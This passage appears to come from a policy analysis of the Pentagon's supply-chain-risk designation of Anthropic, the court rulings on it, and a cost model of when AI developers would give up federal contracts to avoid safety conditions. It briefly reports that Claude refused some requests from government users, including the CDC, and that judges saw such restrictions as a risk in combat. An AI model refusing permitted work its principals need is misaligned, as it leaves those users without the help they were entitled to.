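The majority relied less on the risk of secret sabotage than the government had in California. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges pointed to the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. Claude might therefore refuse a task a commander needed done, even if Anthropic had been completely honest about the model's limits.

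The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, writing that it does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her view is close to Lin's reading of section 3252. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier sides with her, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own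 words pointed to a different kind of threat.

The two courts disagree about why the government acted, but their rulings are compatible. Lin had to judge the president's and Hegseth's posts, which called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure under a different law.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. He noted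 that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What did the refusal cost?

Losing a contract is the normal result of refusing a customer's terms. The government's other measures were penalties beyond that loss, and they varied a lot in how much business they threatened.

| Measure | Business it cut off | Position in late November 2026 |
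|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon chooses another supplier | Anthropic's own sales to the Pentagon | Lawful, as Lin's ruling confirms |
| Section 4713 designation | Use of Claude in Pentagon systems, including by contractors | Upheld; rehearing petition pending |
| Section 3252 designation | Supply of Claude for national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Ruled unlawful |
| President's order to agencies | All federal use | Ruled unlawful for most of the agencies Anthropic sued |
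| Hegseth's boycott | All business with any military contractor | Ruled unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |

The contract was fairly small, with about $2 million committed at first and a ceiling of $200 million. These sums exclude military sales through other companies, such as the use of Claude in Palantir's Maven software. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not been terminated.

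Anthropic declared that if all the penalties took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the 2025 agreement and about a thousand times the money first committed under it. Anthropic was seeking protection, so its estimate may be high, but Lin noted that the government had offered nothing to rebut it.

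Actual losses are much harder to measure because the broadest penalties lasted only four weeks before Lin blocked them. In that time, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Many defense contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude. The damage was also spreading beyond defense. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

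Some government customers soon returned to Anthropic or started using its newer models. In April, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for cyber defense. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying the model around then, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had just banned the company. In October, GSA expanded its civilian agreement with Anthropic.

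The government also cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin's order does not give revenue totals for before and after the ban, and she thought the growth proved little because her injunction had already removed most of the threat. She was right about the boycott, but the section 4713 designation remained in force throughout, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could cope with losing the Pentagon as long as its other customers were free to stay.

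### How reasonable were the two sides?

The Pentagon's basic worry was depending on a supplier that could restrict its operations. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

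Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No officer wants to wait for a software company to answer the phone during an attack. Lawfare reports that officials also worried about guardrails in the model that Anthropic had not disclosed.

Refusals by the model are also a problem. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a delay that a health agency can tolerate might be disastrous in combat.

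All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another model. It is also a reasonable argument for keeping Claude out of the systems Pentagon contractors build, since the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on Claude through a company like Palantir. The section 4713 designation addresses that problem, so it is the easiest of the penalties to defend. But the Pentagon could probably have achieved much the same thing by telling its contractors which models they may use on its work, without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

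The Pentagon's worry doesn't explain why a housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier couldn't use it for unrelated commercial work, so the retaliation claim is strongest for these broader measures. Anthropic had been open about its limits, had offered to help with a handover and, according to Amodei, had no objection to the military operation that the Pentagon accused it of questioning. Hegseth's public statements also read much more like an attempt to punish a critic than a judgment about software.

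### Would refusing a safety obligation lead to the same result?

Anthropic refused a term that would have removed its limits on its own model. The case is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a company refuses government terms, but only indirect evidence of what can happen when one refuses a safety obligation, such as a duty to test.

One difference is how much the government cares about the condition. Two of its most senior figures treated the "any lawful use" term as a test of who controls the armed forces. An administration that describes frontier testing as voluntary seems unlikely to react as strongly to a developer that declined to test its model for biological risks. It seems more likely to respond mildly, such as by giving the contract to a competitor.

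The legal arguments would also change. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on restrictions that could make Claude unreliable in military use, and a company that refuses to run a safety test hasn't restricted anything. But if a company refused to secure its model weights, a hostile government might be able to break into its servers and alter a model before the Pentagon installed it. That would be close to the sabotage that section 3252 was written to prevent, so a designation on those grounds might be easier to defend than the one against Anthropic, and might even survive Lin's reading of the law.

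The developer would probably also have a weaker free speech claim. Lin's ruling relied on Anthropic's public criticism and officials' angry response to it. A company would struggle to show that the government was punishing its speech if it had quietly turned down a security clause and its designation came with a careful technical memo that contained no insults.

The government's dependence on the supplier also matters. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it, and White House staff discussed working together on Mythos within two months of the ban. A developer with a less impressive model would have had less to bargain with.

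CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. That uncertainty has an advantage for anyone who wants stronger safety conditions. If the ruling survives and a developer refuses to protect its weights, a future defense secretary could threaten to exclude it from Pentagon contractors' systems as well as end its own contract. But the secretary could also use that threat to make a developer remove its safeguards.

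## Could developers give up federal contracts to avoid the conditions?

Most frontier developers could afford to leave the federal market. Even at its maximum value, a 2025 Pentagon agreement would bring in well under 1% of revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or SpaceX. Developers probably wouldn't leave over a reporting duty, because it would cost them little. But a firm-wide condition that delayed every release could cost far more than the contracts bring in. A developer facing that condition might stay only because it feared what the government would do if it left.

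### The stay-or-leave comparison

A company that cares only about money should keep its federal contracts as long as:

F + I + P > C

Each term is an amount of profit per year:

- **F** is the profit from federal work that the company would lose by leaving. This is less than the revenue, because running a model for an agency costs money. If computing power is scarce, F is smaller still, since the company could use the same machines to serve someone else.
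- **I** is the indirect gain from being a supplier, such as the test data and threat briefings the Pentagon offered in its 2025 agreements, or a better chance of winning the next contract. It can be negative. SpaceX warned investors that seeming close to the US government or military could put off foreign governments and commercial customers, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).
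- **P** is the penalty the company avoids by staying, multiplied by the chance that leaving would trigger it. When a company leaves an ordinary customer, P is zero.
- **C** is the extra cost of the condition, including staff, legal risk and lost sales. A developer that already reports incidents under California's SB 53 would count only what the federal duty adds.

Suppose a hypothetical developer makes $30 million a year from federal work and values the indirect gains at $20 million. It estimates a 1% chance that leaving would bring a penalty costing it $1 billion, so P, the expected penalty, is $10 million. Staying is therefore worth $60 million a year before subtracting the cost of any conditions.

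An agency now asks this developer for incident reports and a certification every 90 days. Complying requires $3 million in extra staff. The developer estimates the added legal risk at $2 million, partly because damages under the False Claims Act can be triple the government's loss. It keeps its federal contracts despite the $5 million cost, and would keep them even if the cost were ten times as high.

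Suppose the agency instead demands 30 days of government testing before every major release, including models it doesn't buy. The developer has two major releases a year and loses $10 million in profit for each day of delay. The condition costs it $600 million a year, so it gives up its federal contracts.

| Invented figures, per year | Reporting duty | Firm-wide release delay |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from federal work (F) | $30 million | $30 million |
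| Indirect gains (I) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected penalty avoided (P) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the condition (C) | $5 million | $600 million |
| Best choice | Stay | Leave |

The second result depends heavily on P. If the developer saw a 10% chance of a $6 billion penalty, P would rise to $600 million and the developer would stay. The government could also offer better-paid contracts, but it would have to add about $540 million a year in profit for this one developer.

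A developer's choice also depends on its rivals. If every leading developer accepted the same delay, each would lose fewer customers to the others. But any one of them could then gain a 30-day head start by giving up its federal contracts, so the arrangement would be fragile.

### How much are the contracts worth?

The $200 million ceiling on each 2025 Pentagon agreement averages $100 million a year when spread over two years, and the Pentagon initially committed far less.

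The developers' revenues are now far larger. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and SpaceX's was $14.6 billion (Gerut 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The annual rates in the table are these figures multiplied by four, except for Google, where the table uses the 2025 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

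| Company | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share | Other federal income |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 0.25% | Civilian sales and a $3.5 million Cyber Command contract; no published total |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.15% | Civilian sales; no published total |
| Google (Alphabet) | About $400 billion | 0.025% | Cloud services and office software; no published total |
| SpaceX | $58 billion | 0.17% | About $3.9 billion in 2025, mostly unrelated to AI |

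These shares would double if the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling in one year. But OpenAI's share would fall to 0.2% based on the $50 billion in annualized revenue reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

The profit at stake is even smaller. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, and at that margin $100 million of sales would yield $15 million in profit. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic has to train its models whether or not the Pentagon buys them. It could be lower, because Anthropic has been short of computing power and has paid high prices to rent more at short notice.

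By comparison, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company also has to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A year of Pentagon money at the ceiling rate would cover about half a day of that spending.

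Anthropic's results also give a rough idea of what a release delay might cost. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a 30-day delay had pushed all that growth back by a month, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.8 billion lower. That assumption is extreme, since some of the growth surely came from models already on sale. But even a tenth of that loss, $180 million in one quarter, is more than the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a year.

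The actual cost would be much lower if most of the testing took place before the planned release date.

### Companies with more to lose

Some companies have federal business much larger than their AI contracts. The US government accounted for 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). That is about $3.9 billion, or 39 times the maximum annual payment under the Pentagon's AI agreement.

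Most of this business has little to do with chatbots. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that in 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security launch programme and all five American cargo and crew flights to the International Space Station. The broker XTB reports that SpaceX also has more than $6 billion in multi-year government contracts for Starshield, a version of its Starlink satellite network built for national security customers.

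SpaceX is becoming less dependent on the government as its other sales grow. The government's share of its revenue was 25.2% in 2023, and $3.9 billion would be about 7% of annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. But it would still be risking billions of dollars to avoid a condition on a much smaller AI business.

SpaceX wouldn't automatically lose its launch contracts if it refused an AI clause, because the clause would apply only to the contracts that contained it. But it would worry that officials might respond by giving it less work elsewhere. SpaceX warns in its filing that the government can declare it ineligible for new contracts. That would be difficult in practice, because the government has few other ways to get its satellites into orbit.

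Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have large federal businesses. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose all three, along with Oracle, for a cloud program with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for federal customers. Amazon would have trouble finding other customers for data centers built to hold classified data.

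Google and Microsoft also put language models into their office software, so GSA's clause could cover an email program with a built-in AI assistant. To avoid the clause, either company might have to remove the assistant from the federal version or stop selling agencies the software through GSA. Giving up federal sales is much easier for a company that sells only a chatbot.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business outside AI, but they depend on companies that do. SpaceX, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic. If the government tried to stop military contractors from dealing with a developer, as it did with Anthropic, the developer could lose computing capacity as well as sales. A court has ruled the Anthropic boycott unlawful, which makes another one less likely and so reduces P.

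### Google and Project Maven

Google, a leading AI developer, has declined to renew a Pentagon contract before. In 2017, it began working on Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would finish the contract but not renew it the following year.

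The contract was small, although leaked emails suggested that the project's budget could reach $250 million. Even if Google had received all of that in one year, it would have been less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue, which is similar to the shares in the table. In the comparison, F was tiny and C was a staff revolt at a company that needed to keep its researchers. Google also faced no serious penalty for leaving.

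Google soon published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. In October 2018, it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles.

By December 2022, after about four years away from major Pentagon cloud work, Google was back as one of the suppliers in the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme. In February 2025, it removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and that July it won a $200 million Pentagon agreement.

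Project Maven shows that a developer can leave a contract it doesn't need and later return to federal work. It is weaker evidence about how developers would respond to safety obligations, because Google's employees objected to the military use of their work, not to a duty in the contract. Many of them would probably have welcomed a duty to test models for dangerous abilities. If a developer gave up federal work to avoid such a duty, its employees might petition against the decision.

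### The fight over cybersecurity certification

The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, CMMC, is a better parallel for a security duty. It requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive information. The 2020 version had five levels, but after complaints about cost, the Pentagon cut them to three in 2021 and let many companies assess themselves. It didn't start putting the final version into contracts until November 2025, and it is phasing in the requirements over three years.

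The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company a little over $100,000 every three years. For a machine shop that makes $50,000 a year in profit from defense work, that would take about two thirds of the profit, before the cost of any new equipment. OpenAI could easily pay that amount, and perhaps much more, but it also needs the Pentagon far less than the machine shop does.

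Trade groups often warned that CMMC would make small suppliers leave, but there seems to be no reliable count of companies that left because of it. The Government Accountability Office found that the number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts fell by 43% between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, so contractors do leave, or at least stop winning work. But the decline came almost entirely before CMMC, and larger contracts and mergers may explain much of it.

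The clearest effect of the companies' resistance was a narrower certification in the rule, which came years later. Most of the companies that objected did not have to decide in the meantime whether to give up federal contracts.

### Warnings about the GSA clause

AI vendors and their lawyers gave similar warnings about GSA's AI clause in 2026. The law firm Baker Botts wrote that the March draft's terms could make selling through GSA "uneconomic" for AI companies that earn only a fraction of their revenue from the government. Companies would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place in GSA's main catalogue. The firm expected that if the leading developers left, agencies would buy from smaller and less capable vendors.

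Comments on the softer June draft were milder. Companies warned they might have to pursue government contracts outside GSA, Will reports. Palantir said the clause would "significantly undermine the value" of GSA's contracts because its terms didn't fit how companies normally sell AI.

These companies were threatening to stop selling through one agency, which is much easier than giving up the government as a customer. Agencies can often buy the same software through other contracts, so a vendor could avoid GSA's clause and keep most of its federal revenue. If the condition applied to every agency, a vendor could not avoid it by switching to another federal contract.

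Vendors also had good reason to exaggerate, because a warning is easy to make and may get the draft changed, as it arguably did here. The big developers stayed after GSA published its final clause. Anthropic expanded its GSA agreement eight days after the clause took effect, and Google extended its offer in November. These agreements may not contain the new clause, so they don't prove that the companies accepted its terms, but neither company treated the clause as a reason to leave.

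### Do contractors rarely walk away?

Tillipman argues that contractors "rarely walk away" from the government and instead fight over the terms. The history of CMMC and the GSA clause supports this, as does the June 2026 executive order, which OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed after technology executives got the administration to soften it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August companies were still pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

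Her claim needs some qualification for frontier developers. Traditional contractors often depend on the government. Lockheed Martin, for example, makes more than 70% of its sales to the government, so leaving would mean closing most of the company. A developer that gets less than 1% of its revenue from a Pentagon agreement can leave without changing much else. Meta has stayed at the frontier without selling AI to federal agencies.

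Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most relevant test, and it only partly fits her description. The company was willing to lose its Pentagon contract rather than drop its last two restrictions, but it fought the penalties in court and never tried to leave the federal market.

The evidence also has a selection effect. When a proposed condition is burdensome enough to drive companies away, they complain and officials usually soften it, so companies rarely have to leave. Developers could therefore have a lot of bargaining power even if few of them exit. Officials can probably count on developers to accept incident reporting or a security standard, but they can't infer from the same record that developers would accept a month's delay to every release.

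Keeping federal contracts could become more valuable if agencies come to spend billions of dollars a year on AI, or if the prototype agreements lead to larger contracts. The managers of a fast-growing company may accept a condition that costs more than the company's current federal profit because they expect much larger federal profits later.

### Partial exits

A developer could try to keep its federal revenue while limiting which parts of its business a condition affects, instead of accepting the condition for the whole company or giving up all its federal sales.

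Developers often have a subsidiary sign the contract instead of the parent company. The Pentagon's 2025 notices list OpenAI's award under OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google's under Google Public Sector LLC. A clause that binds only "the contractor" might therefore cover only a sales subsidiary that has never trained a model.

An agency can prevent this by writing the clause to cover affiliates, or by requiring the subsidiary to get the parent's written agreement. The parent would find it hard to refuse, since the subsidiary has nothing to sell without the parent's model. But the constitutional limits on firm-wide conditions would still apply.

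The developer could also **sell through a reseller**, as Anthropic does for much of its civilian business. The reseller signs the contract and bears most of the legal risk in return for part of the price. This works best for the developer when a duty doesn't extend beyond the reseller or the cloud company that handles the government's data. It works badly if the reseller must vouch for the developer's conduct, because a cautious reseller would either demand the same promises from the developer or stop offering its model.

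A government-only product is often the most attractive choice. Suppose the invented developer could satisfy the agency by maintaining a separate federal version of its model, at $20 million a year, and delaying only that version. It would keep the $60 million benefit of staying and avoid the $600 million cost of delaying its commercial releases, so it would do better than if it left or accepted the firm-wide duty.

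Unlike vendors under the federal accessibility rule, an AI developer would maintain a separate version for the government if that cost less than delaying its commercial models. Expensive conditions are therefore the most likely to lead to a separate version, but they are also the ones that might otherwise have changed how the developer treats its strongest models.

An agency could rule out a separate version by imposing a firm-wide duty, but the developer would then be more likely to leave or sue. A duty to protect the base model's weights seems a reasonable compromise, because it needn't delay a release and should add fairly little to what developers already spend on preventing theft.

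### Federal powers that don't need a contract

A developer that leaves the federal market is still subject to federal law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models.

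Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns investors that similar actions could happen again. In June, Roytburg (2026) put the risk more bluntly in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, writing that the government can shut the company down.

Export controls apply to commercial sales that no procurement clause covers, and the government could have used them against Anthropic whether or not it had a federal contract. A developer might also fear that officials would be quicker to use such powers against a company that had just given up its federal contracts. If so, P should include that risk, which could easily outweigh the contract's value to the developer.
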